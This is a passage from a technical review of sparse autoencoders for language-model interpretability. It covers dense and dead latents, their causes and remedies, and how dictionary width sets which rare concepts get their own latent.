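The sum rule limits the number of dense latents, so their share of the dictionary must eventually fall as width grows, even if their number doesn't. This makes the share a poor measure. *Llama Scope*, for example, recommends keeping dense latents below 2% of the dictionary. With *k* at 50, at most 500 latents can be dense, which is 1.5% of a dictionary of 32,768 and 0.4% of one of 131,072, so a TopK SAE of either size would meet the guideline however badly its training went.

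The number of dense latents is more informative, but figures for how it changes with width are hard to find. Lieberum and colleagues note that the cluster remains as width grows but do not count the latents in it. Sun and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and measured firing rates over 100 million tokens. They plot results for both widths but do not state in the text how the number of dense latents differs.

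Their main experiment gives a reason to expect a fairly stable number of dense latents. They found the directions that the dense latents of an SAE cover, removed those directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents, as a control, did not have the same effect. The result was similar at both widths. This suggests that dense latents come from particular directions in the model that are active on a large share of text, in which case their number should depend mostly on the model and the layer. Longer training did not remove the dense latents, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

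Many dense latents also form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent's activation cannot be negative, so representing both directions along a line takes two latents. Once a dictionary has such a pair, it does not need extra width to cover that line.

Sun and colleagues examined dense latents aligned with the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, at several dictionary sizes. One pair of these latents reconstructs most of that component. In layer 12, changing the dictionary size or L0 did not remove these latents or produce many more of them.

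Other dense latents could still split in a wider dictionary. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability that the next token begins with a particular letter. The one for C fires on 14% of tokens, while a more specific latent for words starting with "cu" fires on 0.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute this range of specificity to feature splitting. A wider dictionary might have more of these specific latents, and they might fire in place of the latent for C often enough that it fires on less than 10% of tokens. Sun and colleagues did most of their analysis at a single width, so this remains to be tested.

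The number of dense latents also depends on the training method. Lieberum and colleagues note that the very frequent cluster also appears in TopK SAEs but not in Gated SAEs, which use separate calculations to decide whether a latent fires and how strongly. The frequency penalty that Smith and colleagues tried also removed most dense latents. These results are consistent with the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because an SAE can lack dense latents even if the model has dense directions. The number of dense latents in an SAE is therefore not a direct count of those directions. The newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs are less useful for studying dense latents at different widths because their training penalizes frequent firing.

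A high L0 can also produce dense latents. When *k* approaches the number of dimensions in the activations, an SAE can reconstruct them well by using nearly the same *k* directions on every token, much as principal component analysis would. Gao and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. Many dense latents began to appear at a *k* of around 256, and the effect was especially strong at 512. An SAE with a *k* of 256 and only 2,048 latents may have been an intermediate case. This single uncertain case is weak evidence that narrow dictionaries are more prone to the problem.

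Dense latents also lower the mean firing rate of the other latents at a given L0. Suppose 100 latents each fire on 20% of tokens in an SAE with an L0 of 50. They account for 20 of the 50 firings on an average token, which leaves 30 for all the other latents. If this group and the L0 stay the same as the dictionary widens, the mean rate of the others is about 40% lower than L0/*N* at every width, so it still falls almost exactly in inverse proportion to width.

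## Why more latents go dead in wider dictionaries

Wider dictionaries usually have a larger share of dead latents. The sum rule does not require this, because it can hold at any width with every latent firing on at least a few tokens. The extra dead latents must come from the training procedure, the activations, or the test used to classify latents as dead.

### Dead latents counted at different widths

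Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, compared two dictionary widths on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. During training, they counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet. The table compares the two models and gives the number of alive latents, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Width | L0 | Dead | Alive latents |
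|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | Below 300 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | Below 300 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | Below 300 | 65% | 11.7 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 16,384 | 80 | 77.4% | 3,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49,152 | 80 | 89.4% | 5,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49,152 | 240 | 31.2% | 33,800 |

In sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of alive latents grew roughly as the 0.7 power of dictionary width, both from 1 million to 4 million latents and from 4 million to 34 million. The estimate is based on three rounded percentages, which are too few to establish a power law, but they show no sign of the growth slowing down.

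On Qwen3-8B, tripling the width at the same L0 increased the number of alive latents by only 41%. These SAEs were trained on just 50 million tokens. They probably also lacked any method for reviving dead latents, because Naihin and Stambler, who used none, report nearly the same share, 78.3%, for the same layer and the narrower width.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in SAEs with 2 million latents trained on GPT-2 Small activations without countermeasures. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations with countermeasures, 7% were dead. Because the SAEs also differ in size and in the model they were trained on, the gap between these figures doesn't isolate the effect of the countermeasures.

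The trend also appears in SAEs trained on data from a text-to-image model. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) generated many images of a monster from a single prompt. For pairs of these images, they calculated how the model's internal vector for the word "monster" would have to change to make one image more like the other. They trained TopK SAEs of six widths on 50,000 of these changes, with *k* = 32, and counted a latent as active if it was among the top 32 for at least one change.

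| Width | Active latents | Share never active |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 45.6% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 61.5% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 80.1% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 85.9% |

Each doubling of the dictionary width multiplies the number of active latents by 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the added latents are never used, but every doubling adds some that are.

### How a latent goes silent and stays silent

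A latent that never fires cannot learn. Write $z_i$ for the value that latent $i$ computes before the ReLU. The gradient of the loss with respect to its encoder weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\;\mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\;x$$

The middle factor is 1 if $z_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so an inactive latent gets no gradient. Its decoder direction gets none either, because that gradient is proportional to $f_i$. In a TopK SAE, the same is true of any latent outside the top *k*. This explains why dead latents stay dead, but something else must first stop them from firing.

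The L1 penalty can kill latents early in training. Every time a latent fires, the penalty pushes its activation down. If the latent's direction improves the reconstruction, the reconstruction error pushes the activation back up. But directions start out random, and if a latent's direction is unhelpful, both terms push its activation down until it stops firing.

This probably also explains what Bricken and colleagues called the ultralow-density cluster, a group of latents that fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Most latents in their very wide SAEs belonged to it. A replication by Neel Nanda found that the encoder vectors of these latents were nearly parallel, even across training runs, while their decoder directions looked random. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) traces the shared encoder direction to a few neurons that are weakly active on all text.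 The SAE subtracted a bias from its input, which left these neurons with a steady nonzero value, so putting weight on them had the same effect as making the latent's own bias more negative. Anthropic concludes that the L1 penalty had killed these latents before they found a useful direction, which would mean that the cluster is not a collection of very rare features.

**Competition for the top *k* places** can leave latents dead in a TopK SAE. Because a latent's activation grows with the length of its encoder vector, a few latents with long vectors can rank in the top *k* on most tokens. Naihin and Stambler found an extreme case on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, where 91.7% of 65,536 latents were dead with a *k* of 80, even though training included a loss meant to revive them. When they fixed every encoder vector at length one, the share fell to 80.5%. In a variant of TopK that ranks latents by the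 absolute value of their activations, the same change reduced the share from 92.4% to zero.

**A large constant offset** in the activations can decide a latent's fate before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* splits each activation vector into the mean $\mu$ over all tokens and the remainder, which varies from token to token. At the start of training, the biases are zero, so

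$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. When it is large, it determines the sign of $z_i$, so after the ReLU the latent is either zero on every token or positive on every token. Only latents whose encoder vectors are nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ respond mainly to the content of the text.

The paper measures the size of the offset with the ratio

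$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension across tokens. If the encoder vectors start in random directions and the varying term follows a bell curve, the share of latents that never get past the ReLU is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ depends only on the size of the test sample and is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. The formula gives a dead share of about one latent in 100,000 when $\gamma$ is 1 and 30% when $\gamma$ is 8, which is roughly its value in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3. The share approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows, since half of all random vectors point away from the mean.

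Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of latents dead by ReLU at the start of training was 0.82. The formula overestimates deaths in some layers because real activations sometimes have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and these can make an otherwise silent latent fire.

### Which causes get worse with width

The formula for death by ReLU does not contain $N$, so a large offset makes the same share of latents permanently negative whether the dictionary is narrow or wide.

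In a TopK SAE, however, a latent must also beat nearly all the others. When $\gamma$ is large, ranking in the top *k* requires an offset term above a nearly fixed bar, and the share of latents that never clear it is approximately

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)$$

Widening the dictionary at a fixed *k* raises $t_k$ and with it the share of silent latents. The next table shows the formula's results for *k* = 64 and a test sample of 100,000 tokens.

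| Width | Silent at $\gamma = 4$ | Latents that fire | Silent at $\gamma = 8$ | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 91.2% | 720 | 97.0% | 240 |
| 65,536 | 97.9% | 1,380 | 99.5% | 340 |
| 524,288 | 99.5% | 2,420 | 99.9% | 450 |

When $\gamma$ is 8, a dictionary 64 times as wide starts training with fewer than twice as many working latents. As $\gamma$ grows further, the number of latents that fire approaches *k* at any width.

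These are shares at the start of training, and many of the latents recover. In experiments on artificial activations with a $\gamma$ of 20, latents that were dead only because other latents outranked them revived within about 200,000 steps, as the latents above them shrank. Latents whose values were negative on every input took far longer, because they could revive only as training adjusted the SAE's bias to cancel the mean. Some were still dead after 2 million steps. Width therefore increases the kind of death that training reverses more easily, so its effect at the end of training is probably smaller than the table suggests.

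Language models also tend to have small offsets. GPT-2's $\gamma$ is below 1, and SAEs could be trained without dead latents on every language model tested in the paper. A constant offset is therefore unlikely to be the main reason dead latents increase with width in language models generally. It could have contributed in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose $\gamma$ is not public, because the biases of the SAEs trained on that model started at zero.

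A more general cause is that each latent gets too little training. If an SAE with $N$ latents trains on $T$ tokens, the average latent fires $kT/N$ times. For the Qwen3-8B SAEs with a *k* of 80, that is about 244,000 times at the narrower width and 81,000 at the wider one. Training therefore has fewer chances to improve a latent that starts with a poor direction in the wider SAE.

More training data can make up for this, but in practice it rarely grows as fast as the dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to converge grew as about the 0.6 power of width on GPT-2 Small and the 0.65 power on GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, an SAE 32 times as wide would train on 9.5 times as many tokens, so its average latent would fire about 30% as many times during training. They note that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, since it would leave each latent with almost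 no training signal. They did not have the resources to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for their widest SAE to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, rather than training until every latent had settled.

Width also worsens the L1 problem, though less directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) notes that the reconstruction error at the start of training rises with width and could cause trouble in sufficiently large SAEs. The error probably rises because more latents fire at first, each adding a random direction to the reconstruction. Training must then push more activations down, and it may push some of them to zero permanently.

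The learning rate is another possible confounder. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which training converges falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and learning rates that are too high can kill latents. Training every width at the same rate can therefore kill more latents in the wide SAEs. Gao and colleagues also noticed that dead latents became less common when they lowered the learning rate late in some runs.

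| Cause | Does width make it worse? |
|---|---|
| No gradient for silent latents | No, but it makes every other cause last longer |
| L1 penalty on latents without a useful direction | Probably, through a worse starting reconstruction |
| Competition for *k* places | Yes, if *k* stays fixed |
| Constant offset, death by ReLU | No |
| Too few firings during training | Yes, unless training tokens grow in proportion to width |
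| Learning rate too high | Yes, if the rate stays fixed |

The ratio *k*/*N* does not fully explain the share of dead latents. The third Qwen3-8B SAE has three times the width and three times the *k* of the first, so *k*/*N* and the average number of firings per latent during training are the same for both. Yet 31.2% of its latents are dead, compared with 77.4% in the first. The value of *k* itself seems to matter, but Naihin and Stambler do not isolate the reason.

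### What the remedies achieve

**Resampling** periodically replaces the weights of dead latents during training with new ones that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times when training the ReLU SAEs they used for comparison, and those SAEs ended up with about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. Resampling was only one part of that training recipe, so this result does not isolate its effect. Anthropic stopped using it once other changes had reduced dead latents to under 1% and resampling no longer improved the loss.

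**An auxiliary loss** gives dead latents a training signal of their own. In the version that Gao and colleagues introduced, called AuxK, the SAE first reconstructs an activation vector as usual and computes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then picks the dead latents with the highest activations, typically 512 of them, and uses only these to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the error. Training adds the term

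$$\alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

to the loss, with $\alpha$ usually at 1/32. Dead latents thus learn to supply what the alive latents miss, and the extra computation is only about 10%.

The AuxK loss is effective at preventing dead latents on many language models. On Gemma-2-2B, Naihin and Stambler found 54% to 69% of 9,216 latents dead without it, depending on the layer, and almost none dead with it. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents had no dead latents when trained with AuxK. But the per-token TopK SAE with 91.7% dead latents also used AuxK, so AuxK does not reliably prevent dead latents under every selection rule.

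AuxK is also weak against a large offset because it applies a ReLU before computing $\hat{e}$, so latents whose values are always negative still get no gradient. In the experiments on offsets, it helped mainly by preventing new deaths. As the latents that dominated the early competition shrank, they pushed some others below zero, and AuxK helped latents that had lost the competition stay above zero. When $\gamma$ reached 30, most of the permanently negative latents had been negative from the start, and AuxK could do little for them.

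**Copying the encoder from the decoder** at the start of training makes each latent respond to the direction it writes. Each latent therefore first fires on inputs that its direction can help reconstruct, so training is less likely to silence it. In their tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to combining this step with AuxK. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally declined.

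Anthropic's April recipe uses the same initialization but introduces the L1 penalty gradually, from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training. This lets latents learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength. At the end of training, under 1% of latents were dead in a test on 10 million samples. Templeton and colleagues followed this recipe for Claude 3 Sonnet, but 35% and 65% of the latents in their two wider SAEs were still dead.

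**Centering** removes the constant offset $w_i \cdot \mu$ by starting the SAE's bias at the mean of the activations, or at their geometric median, a similar central point. Centering has the clearest measured effect of any remedy, but mainly on protein and vision models.

| Model | Stage | Dead without centering | Dead with centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 (proteins) | Start of training | 83% | Near 0 |
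| AlphaFold3 (proteins) | Start of training | 98% | Under 5% |
| ESM3, layer 24 | End of training | About 75% | Near 0 |

AuxK without centering left about 25% of latents dead on layer 24 of ESM3. Centering made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, which are language models with small offsets.

Centering does not help when the activations vary in only a few directions. In the DNA model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those directions can be selected to fire. About 58% of latents remained dead after training with centering. Rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally eliminated these dead latents.

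Reviving dead latents can improve a dictionary more than widening it. On ESM3, an ordinary SAE's latents matched 61 of 187 known biological concepts at a width of 2,048 and 73 at a width of 8,192. A centered SAE's latents matched 100 at a width of 2,048.

### Rare latents that look dead

Some latents that count as dead would fire in a longer test. If a latent fires on each token independently with probability $f$, the chance that it stays silent for $T$ tokens is

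$$(1-f)^T \approx e^{-fT}$$

Suppose a latent fires once per 11.7 million tokens, a rate of $8.5 \times 10^{-8}$. Over a test sample of 10 million tokens, $fT$ is 0.85, so about 43% of live latents with this rate would not fire and would look dead. The table gives the chance of not firing for other rates and for the test sample sizes researchers have used.

| Firing rate | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
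|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Near 0 |
| 1 in 11.7 million | 99% | 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

These figures are too low because they assume that firings are independent. If a latent fires in bursts of five within the same document, there are a fifth as many bursts as firings, and the 43% figure rises to about 84%.

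This miscounting gets worse in wider dictionaries because their latents fire less often. A latent that fires on one token in a million almost never looks dead in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent with 1/32 of that rate, as might occur in a dictionary 32 times as wide, would look dead in 73% of such samples. Using the same test sample at every width could therefore account for part of the rise in dead latents.

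This effect can explain only some of the 21.8 million dead latents in the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet. Of every 100 latents with a firing rate of 1 in 11.7 million, 43 stay silent and 57 fire at least once. The SAE had 11.7 million alive latents. Even if all of them had this very low rate, only about 8.8 million others with the same rate would have stayed silent. The remaining 13 million dead latents must fire even more rarely or not at all.

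A longer test would help to separate dead latents from rare ones. Among latents that fire on average once in 25 million tokens, 67% would be silent over 10 million tokens but only 2% over 100 million. The original test can also help, because if many of its silent latents are merely rare, many others should have fired only once or twice.

A latent that eventually fires may still be useless. In *SynthSAEBench*, BatchTopK SAEs and a variant called Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents when L0 was low, as measured on 1 million samples. These latents did fire occasionally, but much too rarely to show up in that test. They were not detecting rare features, because even the rarest feature in the artificial data occurs about 500 times in a million samples. *SynthSAEBench* attributes the dead latents to training having settled on a poor solution.

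### Whether dead latents mean that the features have run out

A large number of dead latents is poor evidence that a dictionary has more latents than the model has features. A dictionary that wide might have many dead latents, but latents also die when there are plenty of features left to find.

Latents can go dead even when the data has more features than the SAE has latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, some latents went dead although the artificial data contained 16,384 features and the SAEs had 4,096 latents.

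Experiments that change the SAE but keep the activations the same give similar evidence for language models. On layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, the SAE with 49,152 latents and an L0 of 80 had only about 5,200 live latents. The model cannot have set this limit, since raising L0 to 240 gave 33,800. Naihin and Stambler also tried an encoder that scores each latent mainly by the angle between its vector and the activation, giving less weight to the activation's size. With 16,384 latents, this encoder had about 11,800 alive, three times as many as the ordinary encoder at the same width and L0.

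A low dead count is also weak evidence that many features remain. AuxK trains dead latents to reduce the remaining error, whether or not that error contains features. Naihin and Stambler found that most latents in the BatchTopK SAE with no dead latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B fired mainly on tokens with unusually large activation vectors. Only 13% had a close counterpart in an SAE with the angle-based encoder. The others may still carry information, since a language model judge rated latents from the two SAEs about equally interpretable. However, in a shorter comparison on the same layer, the TopK SAE with 91.7% dead latents had worse reconstruction than the BatchTopK SAE with none, but higher accuracy (73% against 53%) on a test of how well a single latent identifies a human concept.

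The number of alive latents is more informative than the share that are dead. If features were running out, the number of alive latents should level off as width grows, under several training methods and with longer test samples. It had not levelled off in the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet or in those of Skierś and colleagues.

Continued growth may still come from latents dividing. For the same monster concept, Skierś and colleagues found that only 74 principal components explained a significant share of the variation, yet their SAEs had between 1,497 and 9,228 active latents. This would be consistent with division, but 74 directions could also contain thousands of distinct features in superposition.

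## How common a concept must be to get its own latent

The number of alive latents in a dictionary also helps to predict which concepts it will cover. In the feature-completeness study in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues checked whether each of several hundred ordinary words, such as the names of cities and chemical elements, had its own latent in the three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Whether a word had one depended closely on how often it appeared in text, and wider dictionaries covered rarer words.

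### How the study looked for a concept's latent

To test whether a concept had its own latent, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each latent responds to. A human rater judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of what the latent responds to.

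Some latents were hard for the rater to classify. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent whose explanation mentioned "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman latent, but it would just barely have counted if the explanation had said "especially" instead of "such as". They add that most cases were much clearer.

The measurements cover elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts with a single-word name that has few other common meanings, and included both common and rare names. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the SAEs' training data.

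Elements almost always had a latent if the text mentions them often, and had none if it mentions them rarely or never. The other categories followed the same pattern.

### The threshold falls as one over the number of alive latents

The threshold frequency is the frequency at which a concept has a 50% chance of having its own latent. It was similar for all four categories, and in each of the three SAEs it was slightly lower than 1 divided by the number of alive latents. With $A$ for that number,

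$$f_{50} \approx \frac{c}{A}$$

where $c$ is a little below 1. The table gives $1/A$ for each SAE. The last column takes a concept that appears once in 5 million tokens and multiplies its frequency by $A$.

| Width | Alive latents (*A*) | 1/*A* | *A* × frequency, for 1 in 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 0.21 |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.55 |
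| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million | 2.3 |

This concept would probably have no latent in the narrowest SAE and would be more likely than not to have one in the widest.

Templeton and colleagues also replotted the whole coverage curve for each SAE with the frequencies multiplied by $A$. The three curves then roughly coincided, in an S-shape over the logarithm of frequency. A standard curve of this kind is

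$$P(\text{latent}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{c}{A f}\right)^{s}}$$

where $f$ is the concept's frequency and $s$ sets how steeply coverage rises around the threshold. If the curves coincide, the same $c$ and $s$ work for all three SAEs, so a concept's chance of having a latent depends only on the product $Af$. A concept that appears once in a million tokens has about the same chance in the narrowest SAE as one that appears once in 11.4 million tokens has in the widest. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, one of the first published reactions, remarked on how well the curve fits.

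The curves would not coincide if they were rescaled by total width. The threshold is about 1 divided by the width in the narrowest SAE, but close to 3 divided by the width in the widest, where nearly two thirds of latents are dead.

The threshold is much lower than the average latent's firing rate. By the sum rule, the mean firing rate among alive latents is L0/$A$, so at an L0 of 200, the average alive latent would fire about 200 times as often as a concept at the threshold appears. A few very frequent latents raise the mean, and a latent for a named thing usually fires on more than its name. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. So a threshold of 1 in 11.7 million doesn't mean that latents in the widest SAE typically fire that rarely.

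### Zipf's law or too little training data

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold may be connected to Zipf's law, under which English word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.

The connection also requires assuming that a dictionary with $A$ alive latents has one latent for each of the $A$ most common concepts, as the model of Michaud and colleagues predicts for features that are either present or absent. The rarest concept with a latent is then at rank $A$. If the concept at rank $r$ has a frequency of $f_r = C/r$, the rarest one with a latent has a frequency of $C/A$, so the threshold falls in proportion to $1/A$, as it did in the study.

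Zipf's law does not explain why the constant should be close to 1. For English words it is nearer 0.1, since even the most common word makes up well under a tenth of running text. But a dictionary also has latents for grammar, topics, languages and much else, and many of these can be active on the same token. If $C$ were 1, the 11.7 million most common concepts would together occur

$$\sum_{r=1}^{A} \frac{1}{r} \approx \ln A + 0.58 \approx 17$$

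times per token. That fits comfortably within an L0 of up to 300, so a constant near 1 is possible, though nothing in the argument requires it.

A shortage of training data could produce the same pattern. Suppose a concept must appear $m$ times during training before an SAE can learn a latent for it. With $T$ training tokens, the rarest concept the SAE can learn has a frequency of $m/T$. If wider SAEs train on proportionally more tokens, this limit is also inversely proportional to the number of latents, even if the SAE has enough latents to represent rarer concepts.

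These explanations are hard to tell apart for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. In their scaling experiments, Templeton and colleagues found that as the computing budget grows, the best number of latents increases only somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. For SAEs trained with these best values, the amount of training data would grow nearly in proportion to width. Training SAEs of one width on different amounts of data would separate the two explanations. If the threshold moved while the number of alive latents stayed the same, width could not be the whole explanation.

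### What a once-in-a-billion concept would need

Templeton and colleagues extrapolate from the threshold to much larger dictionaries. They expect an SAE to need on the order of a billion alive latents before one uniquely represents a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many alive latents as their widest SAE has, while the range they measured spans a factor of 11.

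The extrapolation does not depend much on the exact form of the law. If the threshold actually fell as $A^{-0.9}$ or $A^{-1.1}$, the rescaled curves would shift apart by a factor of less than 1.3 over the measured range, which would be hard to see in a plot based on a few hundred concepts. Extrapolated to a frequency of one in a billion, these exponents give about 1.6 billion and 0.7 billion alive latents, both still on the order of a billion. A bigger risk is that the relationship changes beyond the measured range, for example because concepts that rare no longer follow Zipf's law.

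A dictionary could also need far more than a billion latents in total for a billion of them to be alive. If the number of alive latents kept growing as roughly the 0.7 power of width, the dictionary would need nearly 20 billion. Training methods that keep more latents alive would reduce this number.

The training data would have to grow as well. Assuming a fixed $m$, Templeton and colleagues conclude that the data needed to learn $N$ latents is proportional to $N$. At the threshold,

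$$T \approx \frac{m}{f_{50}} \approx \frac{mA}{c}$$

No one knows the right value of $m$. If it were 1,000, the widest SAE would need about 12 billion tokens and one with a billion alive latents would need a trillion. Compute grows with the product of latents and tokens, so 85 times as many of each would require about 7,000 times as much compute.

This requirement grows faster with width than the 0.6 to 0.65 power that Gao and colleagues measured for the loss to converge. Both can be right, because a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens hardly affects the average loss. The loss can therefore level off long before the SAE has learned a latent for that concept.

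### The London boroughs, and what a missing latent means

Even the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet lacks latents for many things the model knows. When asked, the model can list all of the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32. They take this as a sign that the model has many more features than they have found.

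The threshold rule would predict missing boroughs if some of the names appear less than about once in 12 million tokens. However, the missing boroughs are not a clean test of the rule, because a simple text search would not measure the frequencies of their names well. Several boroughs have names of more than one word, and Barking is also an ordinary English word.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the SAE's reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The threshold therefore applies to dedicated latents, and the frequency below which an SAE loses a concept could be much lower.

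According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), the most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common ones share latents. In July 2024, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate how relevant a few concepts were to 160,000 short snippets of text, then checked how often the matching latents fired on the relevant snippets. The latents did not fire on some relevant snippets, and there was some evidence that several latents represent a broad topic together. Anthropic could not test the Golden Gate Bridge latent this way because too few snippets mentioned the bridge.

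*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared two ways of matching latents in vision models to attributes that people labelled in images. One picks the single best latent for an attribute. The other builds a small group, adding a latent only if it improves the match, and treats the attribute as present when any latent in the group fires. The groups consistently matched better, so a study that looks for one latent per concept will miss some concepts that a dictionary represents quite well.

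### Weak points in the measurement

The rule is based on three SAEs, all trained on the middle layer of one model. Each category has at most 200 concepts, and those far from the threshold add little information about where it is. With 30 concepts near the threshold, a measured coverage of 50% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. The agreement between four categories supports the rule but doesn't show that it would hold in another model or for a different type of SAE.

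The frequency estimate is probably the least accurate part. A search for a name with a space on either side counts the verb "lead" as the element, as Templeton and colleagues note. It also misses names followed by a comma or a full stop, names in other languages, and passages that describe a thing without naming it. If the search missed half of all mentions of every concept, the true threshold would be twice as high, but the curves would still coincide after rescaling. The proportionality to $1/A$ is therefore better supported than the constant. Errors that differ between categories are more of a problem. For example, city names may well come before a comma more often than vegetable names do.

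The number of alive latents is also uncertain, because a latent that fires only on a concept near the widest SAE's threshold would often be counted as dead in a sample of 10 million tokens. Testing on more tokens would raise the count of alive latents in the widest SAE but barely change it in the narrowest, which would slightly widen the gap between the rescaled curves.

The human judgement could make coverage look too low or too high. A concept would count as missed if its latent ranked sixth on the last token or if the written explanation described the latent badly. But the rater also accepted latents for a subset of the concept. Wider dictionaries tend to have more specific latents, so they could pass this test more often even without a latent for the whole concept.

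Larger dictionaries can also produce more matches by chance, because there are more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues found that their matching scores rise with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs with random weights, so they subtract the untrained score. Chance matches should be a smaller problem for Claude 3 Sonnet, because Templeton and colleagues looked at only five latents per concept, chosen by how strongly they fired, whereas Klotz and colleagues search the whole dictionary for the best match. Running the same three steps on an untrained SAE would have shown how small the problem is.

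After training, Klotz and colleagues also changed one attribute of an image at a time and checked whether the matched latents responded in the right direction. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on this test. Coverage measured by matching may therefore overstate the benefit of a wider dictionary.

### Frequency in which text

A concept that is rare in the SAE's training data may also be rare in the language model's. The two datasets were very similar for Claude 3 Sonnet, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell which one affects whether a concept gets a latent. A rare concept might lack a latent because the SAE saw too few examples of it, or because the language model never formed a clear feature for it.

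Later experiments changed only the SAE's training data. The widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons, and in September 2024 Anthropic reported adding synthetic text on the subject to the training mix. The most relevant latents had concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, but after the change there were latents for much more specific parts of the subject. The language model was the same, so it must already have represented these distinctions. The report gives no frequencies or counts of latents, so it supports the direction of the rule but not its size.

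Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, come closer to measuring coverage against frequency. They started with an SAE of 16,384 latents trained on the activations of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, on general web text. Using a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers, they retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text. They trained the SAE further on this text and, for comparison, trained another copy further on the general text. They then sorted the tokens in physics papers by frequency and counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promotes most strongly in the model's output. At the same L0, the SAE trained on physics text covered many more of the rare tokens.

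This test of coverage is looser than a human judgement that a latent is about one concept, and it applies to tokens rather than concepts. Still, the SAE covered more rare tokens without getting any wider. If the threshold rule holds for frequency in the SAE's own training data, then making a once-in-a-billion concept 100 times more common in that data could let an SAE with about 10 million alive latents learn a latent for it. Other concepts would become rarer in that data and might lose their latents.

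Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. The SAE then detected rare concepts better, but its latents were somewhat less specific.

### Later tests of the rule

No one seems to have published a replication of the threshold measurement on another language model, but researchers have tested one of its consequences. A concept common enough to get a latent in a narrow dictionary should be well above the threshold in a wide one, so most latents should have counterparts at every larger width.

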